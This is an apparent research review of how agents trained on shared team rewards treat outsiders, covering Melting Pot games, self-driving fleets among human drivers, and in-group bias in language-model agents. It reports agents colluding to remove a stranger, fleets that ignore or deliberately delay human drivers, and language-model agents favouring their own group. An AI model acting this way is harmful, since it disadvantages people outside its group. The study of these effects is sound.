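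The companion study helps test this. It used 30 agents, divided in one version into five teams of six. With c = 1 and b = 2, agents cooperated with teammates and defected on outsiders, but with b = 5 they cooperated with both. The gain from defecting on an outsider was c/6, or about 0.17, in both cases, so its small size can't explain why agents cooperated with outsiders only when b was 5.

The results for different team sizes are also evidence against the same idea. When b was 5 or 10, agents cooperated with outsiders in teams of every size from 2 to 15, even though they would have gained from defecting, by 0.5 in the smallest teams and about 0.07 in the largest. Only agents without teammates, who kept the whole gain of 1, learned to defect.

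The gain may still have been too small compared with the noise. A larger b makes teammates' rewards vary more, so the same gain is harder to detect. But noise alone should leave some agents cooperating and others defecting, and almost all of them cooperated. The reward for cooperating with a teammate explains this, because raising b from 2 to 5 in teams of six increases it from about 0.17 to 0.67. Most likely, agents learned to cooperate with teammates and did the same with outsiders, where the resulting loss was too small compared with the noise for them to unlearn the habit.

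A weakness of this explanation is that the habit would have to have spread from a few rewarding encounters, since an agent in a team of two met its teammate in only one game out of 15. Training a separate network for dealing with outsiders would test the explanation, because nothing learned with teammates could then carry over.

If the explanation is right, outsiders benefited from a learning error that better credit assignment could remove. A difference reward would give an agent the full gain of 1 each time it defected on an outsider, instead of a fifth of that gain, without the noise from its teammates' games.

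### Sharing the work in Clean Up

Radke and colleagues also trained six agents, in three teams of two, on Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. They tried 21 combinations of the three weights and ran each eight times. Purely selfish agents earned the least. The table gives the average reward per agent and episode for four of the other combinations.

| Self-focus | Team-focus | System-focus | Average reward |
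|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

With a whole-population reward, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received a sixth of the reward for every apple, whoever picked it, so they had little reason to pick apples themselves. With a self-focus of 0.2, an apple was worth 0.33 to the agent that picked it and 0.13 to each of the others, instead of 0.17 to all six. Four agents then picked and two cleaned, which raised the average reward by 33%. The researchers suspect that credit assignment caused the original problem, as it does for lazy agents, although these agents were doing the wrong job rather than idling.

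Strongly team-focused agents did almost as well, even though their reward included nothing for other teams. In a typical run with a team-focus of 0.8, two of the three teams each had one cleaner and one picker. Having a cleaner could benefit a team because its own picker then gathered more apples, and the clean river also helped the other teams. Both members of the third team picked apples and left the cleaning to the other teams. If all four pickers gathered the same number, the third team earned twice as much as either of the others.

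When team-focus fell to 0.6, only one team divided the work properly. One agent on another team tried to pick apples when it should have been cleaning the river, which became too dirty to support all the pickers.

The companion study had already found a similar advantage for small teams in Clean Up. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six agents who shared all their rewards or six who shared none. Leaving other teams out of the reward did little damage in this game because a team couldn't keep the benefits of a clean river to itself, but in Oasis two agents could keep the food by driving the third away.

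## How do agents trained on shared reward treat strangers?

Agents trained on a shared reward usually treat strangers much as they learned to treat each other. In the largest set of tests, strangers earned more on average when playing with these agents than with agents trained on individual rewards, but strangers who refused to cooperate could exploit the agents trained on a shared reward. The shared reward in these tests covered every player in the game, so the results apply to strangers who replace a player whose reward counted during training, not to players the reward never included.

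### The Melting Pot tests

The tests come from Melting Pot, the suite in which Leibo and colleagues put trained agents into a familiar game with a background population of strangers. The map and rules stay the same, so any change in the agents' results comes from the strangers.

The first version had 21 games for two to sixteen players, and about 85 tests. To create the strangers, Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents with specially designed rewards and sometimes combined several learned behaviours with a simple script. One stranger in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only while somebody else is cleaning. In some tests, the agents being tested are the majority and meet a few newcomers. In others, they join an established population as a minority, or the two groups are equal in size.

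Melting Pot's main score counts only the trained agents' return. If six trained agents each raised their return from 5 to 5.2 by reducing the returns of two strangers from 1 each to 0, the main score would rise. The harm would show only in the strangers' returns.

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained one version of each on individual rewards and another on the average reward of all the players. They didn't train shared-reward versions for the four zero-sum games, where that average is always zero, so the full comparison covers 17 games. They trained each version only once per game, so luck may have affected individual results.

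### How strangers exploited shared-reward agents

On average, the shared-reward agents earned less in the tests than the agents trained on individual rewards. Often this gap appeared only when strangers were present. In Commons Harvest: Open, sixteen agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when few other apples are nearby and never grow back once a patch is bare. Two of the tests add strangers who strip the patches and often attack other players. The table gives the average return of the trained agents.

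| Strangers among the 16 players | A3C, individual | A3C, shared | OPRE, individual | OPRE, shared | V-MPO, individual | V-MPO, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Two | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Six | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |

Among themselves, the shared-reward agents left enough apples to grow back and earned three to four times as much as the selfish agents. Adding two greedy strangers removed most of that advantage. With six strangers, the shared-reward agents did worse than the selfish ones, which already earned little because they overharvested.

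The same thing happened in a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, who meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Whoever earns less in an encounter also sits out 200 of the game's 1,000 steps, so cooperating with a defector loses an agent time as well as points. Among themselves, shared-reward agents earned between 18.6 and 22.8 per game, depending on the algorithm. When six of them played with two habitual defectors, the shared-reward agents earned only 6.2 to 6.6, slightly less than the 7.0 to 7.4 that selfish agents earned in the same test.

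Leibo and colleagues explain that the shared-reward agents had learned only cooperative strategies because they had trained only with each other. But exploitation doesn't account for all their low scores. In Stag Hunt, two agents who both hunt stag earn 4 each, an agent who hunts stag alone earns nothing, and an agent who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does. A shared-reward A3C agent that visited a population of hare hunters earned 6.6, compared with 28.6 for a selfish one. The hare hunters gained nothing from the visitor's mistake, since their payoff didn't depend on its choice.

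In Clean Up, agents trained on shared reward earned more than selfish agents, even when free-riders exploited them. Selfish agents earned almost nothing among themselves because none of them cleaned the river. When three free-riders joined four trained agents, selfish trained agents again earned nothing, while V-MPO agents trained on shared reward earned 28.4, down from 188.6 without the free-riders.

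*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 games and three training runs per game. Shared-reward agents again earned less overall, but they did best in several social dilemmas, this time including the prisoner's dilemma. The games, the strangers and the training setup had all changed, so it isn't clear which change caused the different results.

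### What the strangers gained

The habits that made shared-reward agents exploitable also benefited strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting earns 1 less, and its partner earns 3 more, whatever the partner does. Leibo and colleagues found that strangers earned more on average with the shared-reward version of each algorithm than with the selfish version. The strangers' earnings were usually at least as equal, too. One exception was the game of Chicken, where strangers earned much more but slightly less equally, probably because some found no shared-reward agent to exploit.

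Strangers didn't get this benefit in the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games. In one of the Chemistry games, where players carry molecules to keep reactions going, shared-reward OPRE agents earned 5.1 among themselves and selfish ones earned 237.9. Agents that hadn't learned the task couldn't help strangers with it. Leibo and colleagues blame the lazy-agent problem, which fits the Chemistry result but explains the cooking games less well, because the selfish agents also earned nothing there among themselves.

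The averages exclude the zero-sum games, where strangers must lose whatever the trained agents gain. They also exclude every test in which the trained agents were the majority, because those tests had too few strangers to measure reliably. The second exclusion is a serious gap because a lone stranger is the easiest target for an established group. In some of the remaining tests, a single trained agent joined seven strangers and could do little to help or harm them.

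### Why didn't the agents treat strangers differently?

Most likely, the agents had never had a reason to distinguish strangers from anyone else. The training reward counted every place in the game equally, so an agent gained by helping whoever filled each one. Nothing marked the strangers as different, either. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a colour, but the game reshuffles the colours every time, so an agent can use them to track an individual during one game but not to tell who trained with whom.

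*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition based on four Melting Pot games. One team thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect on strangers. But it found the two groups too hard to distinguish using the images its agents saw, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

The highest-reward policy towards outsiders would depend on whether agents could recognise their teammates. Suppose agents were trained in teams, and each team had a shared reward and its own colour. An agent that could see the colours would do best by cooperating with teammates and defecting on everyone else, as in Radke and colleagues' games. With the payoffs above, an agent that couldn't see them would do best by cooperating whenever more than a third of its partners were teammates, so outsiders could benefit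 from not being recognised. Even agents that can see the colours may not learn the highest-reward policy, since Radke and colleagues' agents sometimes cooperated with outsiders.

If all of an agent's training partners were blue, its behaviour towards a red stranger would be harder to predict, because nothing in its training would have taught it what red means. A tester could make the same stranger blue in half the games and red in the rest. If the stranger earned less when it was red, the agent would be reacting to the colour and not to the stranger's behaviour.

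### Groups that recognised their own members

Some competitors in the 2023 contest gave their agents a way to recognise each other. The organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 unseen tests, counting only the trained agents' own return. In one game, Territory: Rooms, nine players earn rewards by claiming walls and can remove each other for the rest of the game.

The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand. In Territory: Rooms, each agent started with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger. The agents then took over strangers' walls and attacked any strangers they could reach. Another team trained its agents on the sum of all their rewards, but added handwritten rules for identifying each other before invading other players' territory, so its agents' aggression can't be attributed to the shared reward alone.

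Trivedi and colleagues found that entries that earned high returns for themselves often left the strangers badly off, especially if they used handwritten rules. In one game, two agents from the same entry removed the only stranger and then shared the territory. They seem to have harmed the stranger for their own gain, because the contest did not count the stranger's return and removing a rival left more walls to claim. The game shows that agents who recognise each other can work together to remove a stranger, but not that training on a shared reward would lead them to do so.

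Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to see how much cooperation contributed to the leading entries' scores. They estimated seven social abilities for each entry from its scores in tests that required them. The top entries did especially well in tests that required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at following conventions and returning cooperation. Some of the abilities were needed in only a few tests, so the estimates are rough.

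### Is a bad partner a hostile one?

An agent can make a stranger worse off because it doesn't know how to work with them. In one Collaborative Cooking test, one visiting agent joined three competent cooks. A visitor that acted at random earned 198.6, since the others could do most of the cooking. V-MPO visitors earned less, with 165.2 for the one trained on shared reward and 125.0 for the selfish one. Agapiou and colleagues later found that a random visitor did better in this kind of test than any trained one, because it stayed out of the cooks' way.

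Incompetence explains this better than hostility does, because the same agents had failed to learn to cook with each other. The rewards alone could suggest hostility, since the visitor gives up some of its own reward while disrupting the strangers' work.

Agents that learn a task may still depend on their partners' habits. In Pure Coordination, eight players collect tokens of three colours, and pairs who meet earn more if their colours match. Selfish A3C agents earned 4.4 among themselves, but one that visited a population with a different favourite colour earned only 1.1. An agent trained specifically for that visit earned 3.2, so the visitor could have done much better by adapting. Dislike of strangers is unlikely to explain the visitor's low score, because all the players look identical and both players lose from a mismatch.

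Coordination can break down without strangers. The selfish OPRE agents that earned 237.9 in Chemistry had each specialised in part of the work. Copies of a single agent earned 1.5 when they filled every place.

Hu and colleagues gave a simple example of the problem in 2020. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each gets a reward of 1, or 0.9 if it is the tenth lever. Agents trained together can settle on any of the first nine levers and get 1 every time. If two agents trained separately and each settled on one of those nine at random, they match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would each get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, because its reward is different.

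Agents that have trained only with copies of themselves have similar difficulties with people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested such agents with human partners in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The agents coordinated much better with each other than with people, and agents trained with a model of human play worked better with people. The agents were rewarded for the dishes that the pair served together, so they had nothing to gain from obstructing the person.

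A tester could separate poor coordination from ill will by letting the agent practise with the stranger and then checking whether it still gets in the way. An agent that was only confused should improve once it can predict what the stranger will do, while a hostile one would keep obstructing the stranger even though it could earn more reward by helping or standing aside.

Research on teamwork with unknown partners, often called ad hoc teamwork, suggests that better coordination skills help a good deal. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups possible partners by behaviour and prepares a policy for each group. While working with a new partner, the agent infers the partner's intentions and switches to the best-fitting policy. This significantly improved teamwork in Overcooked. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi,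 Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead encourages agents to pay attention to the same prominent objects as their partners, so that they rely less on private conventions. These agents also worked better with unknown partners. Neither method requires giving strangers more weight in the reward.

Language-model agents can have trouble with unfamiliar partners too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that adapted the Melting Pot method to conversation, with situations such as haggling and organising collective action at work. Some agents did moderately well in negotiations, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest didn't compare agents trained on different rewards, so we can't infer from these failures how a shared reward affects strangers.

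An agent that is good at predicting strangers won't necessarily treat them well, because that depends on what it has learned to gain from them. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to adapt to newcomers by consulting a memory of how other agents had behaved. The method made the agent better both at cooperating with unfamiliar teammates and at competing against unfamiliar opponents.

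## What happens to people left out of the sum?

In traffic simulations, people left out of a fleet's reward usually lose a little time when they only share the road with the fleet, and much more when they need its help. Human drivers benefit from such a fleet only as a side effect, unlike the strangers in Melting Pot, who filled positions whose rewards had counted during training.

### A merge that needs several cars to make room

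In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a car trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. The traffic on the highway is a mix of self-driving and human-driven cars, and no single car can open a large enough gap. One self-driving car has to slow down and hold back the vehicles behind it while others speed up ahead. Each self-driving car learns from a reward with three parts:

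R = λ_E × (own driving) + λ_C × (other self-driving cars) + λ_S × (human drivers)

The designer chooses the three weights. Setting λ_S to zero gives a fleet reward that leaves people out, and setting λ_C to zero as well makes each car selfish. The researchers trained the cars for 15,000 runs and tested them in 3,000 more varied ones, with either a self-driving or a human-driven car on the ramp.

| What the highway cars' reward covers | Self-driving car on the ramp | Human-driven car on the ramp |
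|---|---|---|
| Own driving | failed in more than half of attempts | failed in most attempts |
| Own driving and the fleet | merged almost every time | failed in most attempts |
| Own driving, the fleet and human drivers | merged almost every time | merged in most attempts |

Cars with the fleet reward made room for self-driving cars, whose success counted towards that reward, but not for human-driven ones. They could tell the two apart because their input showed each kind separately. Melting Pot's agents had no input that marked strangers as such, which may have protected the strangers.

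Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the merging car rather than the highway cars. A self-driving car on the ramp was better at finding its own way in, even when all the others were selfish. The human-driven car gives a cleaner comparison because the same kind of driver failed under one reward and succeeded under another.

Even there, the human part of the reward included a bonus when the human-driven car completed its merge, in addition to counting people's speed. In a longer companion paper, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) explain that this kind of bonus had roughly ten times the effect of the other parts and dominated the training. The experiment therefore shows that cars learn to make room for people when the designer rewards them for doing so. It is less clear that rewarding them for human drivers' speed alone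 would have been enough.

In the companion paper, 4 self-driving cars drove among 20 human-driven ones. When only one of the four had a reward that included human drivers, the human-driven car trying to merge failed in 74.4% of runs. When all four did, it failed in 12.2%. One helpful car makes little difference, so the driver trying to merge depends on the whole group.

Nearly every failed merge also counted as a crash, because the simulated car couldn't stop, so it hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. A real driver would usually brake or push in, so these figures are a better measure of how often the fleet made room than of how many people it would injure. The simulated human drivers followed fixed formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes, and Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that their model was rather conservative.

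Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, used a wider range of drivers, from aggressive ones who follow half a second behind the next car to conservative ones who follow three seconds behind. But they compared selfish cars only with cars whose reward counted everyone, and did not include the fleet-only reward. They also say the ideas need further work before use on real roads.

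### Failing to help and doing harm

The fleet-only cars didn't have to do anything to the driver on the ramp. They only had to carry on as they were. Suppose that making room would delay four fleet cars by 2 seconds each and save the human driver 30 seconds. If the fleet puts weight w on the driver's time, helping changes its reward by

30w − 8

which is positive when w is above about 0.27. An indifferent fleet, with a weight of zero, therefore won't give people any help that costs it something, but it also won't harm them unless it gains by doing so.

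It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. The driver on the ramp would have merged easily on an empty highway, so in that sense the fleet made things worse. But human drivers in the same places might not have made room either. Calling the fleet's behaviour harmful would require comparing it with ordinary traffic, and these experiments only compare one reward with another.

Helping human drivers may not have disadvantaged the self-driving cars. In the companion paper, both groups travelled further on average when the reward included everyone than when the self-driving cars were selfish. If the fleet gains from a smooth merge, its cars could in principle learn to make room for people from a fleet-only reward. The bonus may have mattered mostly because it made that benefit easier to learn.

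### Six rewards for the same fleet

Choosing routes through a town tests whether a fleet of self-driving cars avoids harming human drivers more than whether it helps them, because the drivers can reach their destinations without it. Akman and colleagues simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, who all set off within the same hour and had three routes each to choose from. The drivers spent 1,000 simulated days learning which routes were fast. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with self-driving cars, which learned for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers kept their habits fixed. For the last 2,000 days, both the drivers and the cars could adapt.

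The researchers tried six rewards, running each three times. The table shows the change in average travel times from the days before the self-driving cars arrived.

| Reward | What each car learns to do | Fleet's travel time | Human drivers' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | shorten its own trip | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative | shorten its own trip and the fleet's average | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
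| Social | shorten its own trip and everyone's average | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Competitive | shorten its own trip and lengthen the human average | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Malicious | lengthen the human average | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |
| Altruistic | shorten everyone's average | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |

Pooling rewards within the fleet added almost nothing to the harm. Human drivers' trips took 0.71% longer under the collaborative reward and 0.70% longer under the selfish one, or about two seconds on a five-minute trip in either case. The difference between the two rewards is too small to be meaningful with only three runs. Under both, the cars crowded onto the best routes, and a few more people ended up on the slowest one. Neither reward gave the cars an incentive to delay people, so the harm came from indifference.

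The malicious fleet delayed people by about 16 seconds on a five-minute trip. Its cars used the longest route more, probably because that route has priority at a junction near the destination, where traffic on it can hold up cars on the other two routes. But even with this fleet in town, people travelling between some pairs of places had slightly faster trips than before.

Poor route choices alone could have caused some of that delay, since the malicious cars lost so much time themselves. But the altruistic cars also lost a lot of time, and human drivers gained slightly from their presence, so bad routing by the fleet doesn't automatically slow everyone else down.

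The altruistic cars also made the average trip 7% longer, although they were supposed to shorten everyone's trips. Akman and colleagues suggest that this behaviour was hard to learn, perhaps because one car's choice barely changes the town's average. But difficulty in learning may not be the only cause. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which altruistic cars improve traffic overall, make it worse or leave it unchanged while human drivers keep choosing routes selfishly.

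### Why did pooling change so little?

The collaborative reward was much closer to a selfish one than its name suggests. Half of it was the car's own travel time, and the other half was the average travel time of fleet cars that set off within about five minutes of it. If departures were spread evenly over the hour, that average would include about 63 cars. A minute of the car's own time would then count about 64 times as much as a minute of another car's, so the car would take a one-minute detour only if this saved the others more than 64 minutes in total. With a full shared team reward, it would take the detour if this saved them more than one minute in total.

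The same arithmetic applies to the social and competitive rewards, where each human driver's trip was a tiny part of an average. This explains why the first four rows of the table are so similar. The experiment shows that a slight concern for the fleet did no extra damage to outsiders, but it can't show what a fully pooled reward would do.

In the merge experiment, the other cars' rewards were added up without averaging, and a large bonus depended on a single vehicle, so including or excluding that vehicle could change what the cars did. The driver on the ramp also had only one way onto the highway, while a driver in Csömör who met a crowded road could try another the next day.

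### When a selfish fleet helps other drivers

Jamróz and colleagues modelled a fully pooled fleet, in which a central operator splits the cars between two routes each day to minimise the fleet's total travel time. This objective is a shared team reward that leaves out the human drivers, though they call the strategy selfish. The operator calculates the best split with perfect knowledge of what the human drivers will do, so the model shows what a fleet could gain, not what cars would learn.

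Route A is short but fills up quickly, and route B is longer with more room. Their travel times in minutes are

A: 5 × (1 + (cars on A / 500)²)

B: 15 × (1 + (cars on B / 800)²)

Suppose 650 of 1,000 human drivers take route A and 350 take route B. Not everyone takes the faster route, because people have different tastes and an imperfect idea of travel times. A fleet then replaces some of them, and the remaining drivers keep splitting 65 to 35. The table shows the best choice for fleets of two sizes.

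| Fleet size | Fleet cars on A | Time on A | Time on B | Change for each fleet car | Change for each human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.5 min | 17.9 min | – | – |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 min | 17.3 min | 37 seconds faster | 25 seconds slower |
| 800 | 482 | 12.5 min | 18.5 min | 6 seconds faster | 24 seconds faster |

The small fleet sends every car down A. Its cars save time on average, but the 900 human drivers together lose about six times as much as the fleet gains. The large fleet keeps many of its cars off A, because each extra car there would slow hundreds of its own by about 1.5 seconds. People on A benefit from the clearer road without giving anything up, and they gain more than the fleet, which has to send a larger share of its cars the slow way.

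In the full simulations, where human drivers kept learning, the fleet harmed them until it made up about a quarter of the traffic, and benefited them after that. But in light traffic, human drivers lost more as the fleet grew, and in very heavy traffic the fleet made little difference to anyone.

The fleet in Csömör made up 31% of the traffic, and people there still lost time. Its cars learned separately from nearly selfish rewards, so they had little incentive to spread out for the benefit of the other cars in the fleet, as the operator's large fleet does. The road networks were also very different.

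A small fleet's behaviour doesn't reveal its motive. In the example, a fleet of 100 whose only goal was to delay people would also send every car down A. In simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, small malicious fleets also behaved much like selfish ones. Large fleets were easier to tell apart, because the malicious ones could make traffic swing back and forth between the routes and lengthen everyone's trips, including their own.

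An operator might still profit from hurting people. In another simulation, drivers could switch between their own cars and the fleet. Fleets that tried to delay human drivers generally ended up with the largest share of the traffic. The switching rule was a simplified guess at how people would behave, so the result is more a warning about incentives than a forecast.

### Small groups and shared interests

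A few cars can also gain at others' expense. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles, 10 of them self-driving, that all took the same road. No vehicle could save time by switching to the other road alone. But when three self-driving cars switched together, an adaptive traffic light adjusted to them and each arrived sooner. Everyone left out of this group, including other self-driving cars, could have a longer trip.

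The researchers found the club by checking every possible group, not by training cars to form one. A shared reward for the three cars would favour the switch, but learning cars might never try it, since whichever car switched first would lose time.

In other cases, a reward that counts delays to other cars in the fleet helps everyone. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards on a small two-route network. The first counted only a car's own travel time. The second added the delay the car caused to other self-driving cars, and the third added the delay it caused to all drivers, including people. The table averages the results of three learning methods in the version of the simulation without random variation.

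| Reward | Self-driving cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Own time | 63.9 seconds | 66.6 seconds |
| Own time and delay to the fleet | 57.5 seconds | 51.5 seconds |
| Own time and delay to everyone | 58.3 seconds | 51.3 seconds |

In this study, leaving human drivers out of the reward made almost no difference to them. The researchers had chosen a network where the best traffic pattern for everyone is also one that no driver would want to leave. Selfish cars had nothing to gain by delaying people, but they often failed to find the best pattern. Counting the delay to other fleet cars gave them a clearer signal, and human drivers benefited from the better routing. The researchers note that individual and common interests rarely match so well in complex road systems.

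### Larger networks and real drivers

None of these experiments put a trained fleet among real drivers, and there is little evidence on pooled rewards in larger networks. The simulations of Ingolstadt and Provins by Psarou and colleagues use real street maps, but they compare selfish cars with cars that also count the delay they cause to everyone. *URB* (2025), a set of tests covering 29 real road networks, found that current methods for training many agents together perform poorly at this scale. If human drivers do badly in a large simulation, it might therefore be because the cars hadn't learned their task.

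Cars that haven't learned their task can greatly delay people. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) replaced 10 of 22 human drivers on a two-route network with learning cars. Human trips averaged 53.1 seconds before the change. After the cars trained with VDN and QMIX, two methods built for teams with a shared reward, human trips averaged 67.1 and 66.2 seconds, respectively. That is about 25% longer, though percentages from such a tiny network don't carry over to a town.

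The shared reward may not have caused the delays. Two methods that trained each car separately lengthened human trips slightly more, to 67.9 and 71.5 seconds, while the best method brought them down to 51.2 seconds. The unsuccessful cars kept changing routes almost at random, and everyone had to wait behind them.

These researchers also doubt that simulators are ready to train such fleets. Simulated commuters make the same trip at the same time every day, whereas people change their plans, stay at home or pick a road for no obvious reason. If developers finish the training on real streets, people will have to put up with the cars' mistakes, and even the methods that succeeded on the two-route network needed the equivalent of years of daily commuting.

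## Do language-model agents turn against outsiders?

Language-model agents often favour members of their own group, but researchers have barely tested whether the agents would give anything up to hurt outsiders. The main experiments also bear only indirectly on shared team rewards, because the models weren't trained on a team's summed reward. Researchers instead gave them group names or a record of past dealings and watched how they treated each group. An outsider in these experiments is just a member of the other group. Because models first learn from human writing, they may already have a bias that didn't come from any reward formula, or a reluctance to harm people that training on a shared reward might weaken.

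### The minimal-group task

Most of these studies adapt an experiment that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. The experimenter sorts people at random into two groups with meaningless names. Each person then divides points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, knowing nothing else about either. People still often favour their own group.

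Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran the task with 64 language-model agents in two groups. An agent picked one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. Three versions of the task varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. Suppose the middle option gives both recipients 12 points. The option that most favours the insider might then give the insider 18 points and the outsider 6 if the outsider loses one point for each point gained, or 18 and 0 if the outsider loses two.

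When both recipients came from the same group, the agents chose options near the middle. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents favoured the insider in all three versions. This suggests that they valued the insider's points more than the outsider's, but they may still have given the outsider's points some value. For example, an agent that gives the insider's points a weight of 1 and the outsider's a weight of 0.4 gains 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 from each step that gives the insider one point and takes two from the outsider.

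### Does it matter if the outsider is human?

The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Choices moved back to the middle in all three versions, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think that models learn group favouritism from human writing, but also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which overrides the favouritism when they are told they are dealing with a person.

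That norm would protect people only while the agent believes they are human. Wang and colleagues report that the bias can return when an agent is unsure whether it is dealing with a person. The agent may then be treating the person as it would treat an unfamiliar agent, without having anything against people.

In Melting Pot, strangers probably benefited because the trained agents couldn't tell them apart from their usual partners. A person dealing with Wang and colleagues' agents could be worse off if the agents didn't recognise them as human.

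### Five hundred turns of small favours

A slight preference can grow when agents meet repeatedly. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated communities of 20 agents, split evenly between groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise it or gossip about someone else. The simulation scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1. Cooperating raised trust by 0.2, for example, and criticism lowered it by 0.15. The agents saw their trust scores before acting, so early favours could encourage later ones.

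Lee tested models from six families, with 20 simulations per model in each condition. The agents trusted both groups about equally when they couldn't see their partners' group labels, but all six models treated insiders better when they could. By the end, average trust was higher for insiders than for outsiders by 0.014 in OLMo, the smallest gap, and 0.100 in Qwen3, the largest. The gap was still growing after 500 turns.

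The agents discriminated mostly by withholding kindness from outsiders. Llama's share of compliments was 11.9 percentage points higher with insiders than with outsiders, and its share of neutral actions was 11.5 points lower. These differences almost cancel, so the combined share of its other actions barely changed. None of the models criticised or gossiped more overall once the labels were visible, although both actions were available throughout.

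Outsiders could still end up worse off than if nobody had seen the labels. Among the Falcon agents, average trust was about 0.671 with hidden labels. With visible labels, trust in insiders was almost unchanged at 0.670, but trust in outsiders fell to 0.624, and that drop accounts for the whole gap between the two groups.

Lee also limited each agent to two cooperative acts or alliance offers in every ten of its own turns, to see whether scarcity would make the bias worse. The limit didn't significantly increase the bias for any model, but it isn't a clean test of rivalry because the simulation turned any further attempts into neutral actions, which left agents with fewer ways to favour insiders.

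All the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to leading models. The agents also gave up nothing by doing favours in the main test.

### What changes when giving is costly?

Much of the bias may come from asking models to make choices that require no sacrifice. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) compared choices that did and did not require a sacrifice across fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the standard set-up, eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one insider and one outsider, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which the group labels and the log were shown or hidden.

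In the free version of the task, an agent had to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it could keep some or all of them. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. The label effect in the table is the favouritism that visible labels produced when the agent had no log of earlier rounds. The history effect is the favouritism that the log added.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
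|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

An effect of 6.23 means that GPT-4.1 mini gave roughly eight points to the insider and two to the outsider because of a meaningless name. The effect fell to 1.84 once the model could keep points, partly because it had fewer to give away. In a related test, it kept about four points and divided the other six, and the same proportional bias would then produce an effect of about 3.7. The actual effect of 1.84 was lower, so the model also divided the points it gave away more evenly.

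The wording of the free task seems to have encouraged extreme choices. With the original wording, GPT-4.1 mini gave everything to one recipient in more than half of its decisions. Deleting a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way reduced that share to 25%, and letting it keep points reduced the share to zero. Chen concludes that having nothing to lose encourages a model to act out its group membership. The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues' task, where the agent choosing between two recipients also had nothing to lose.

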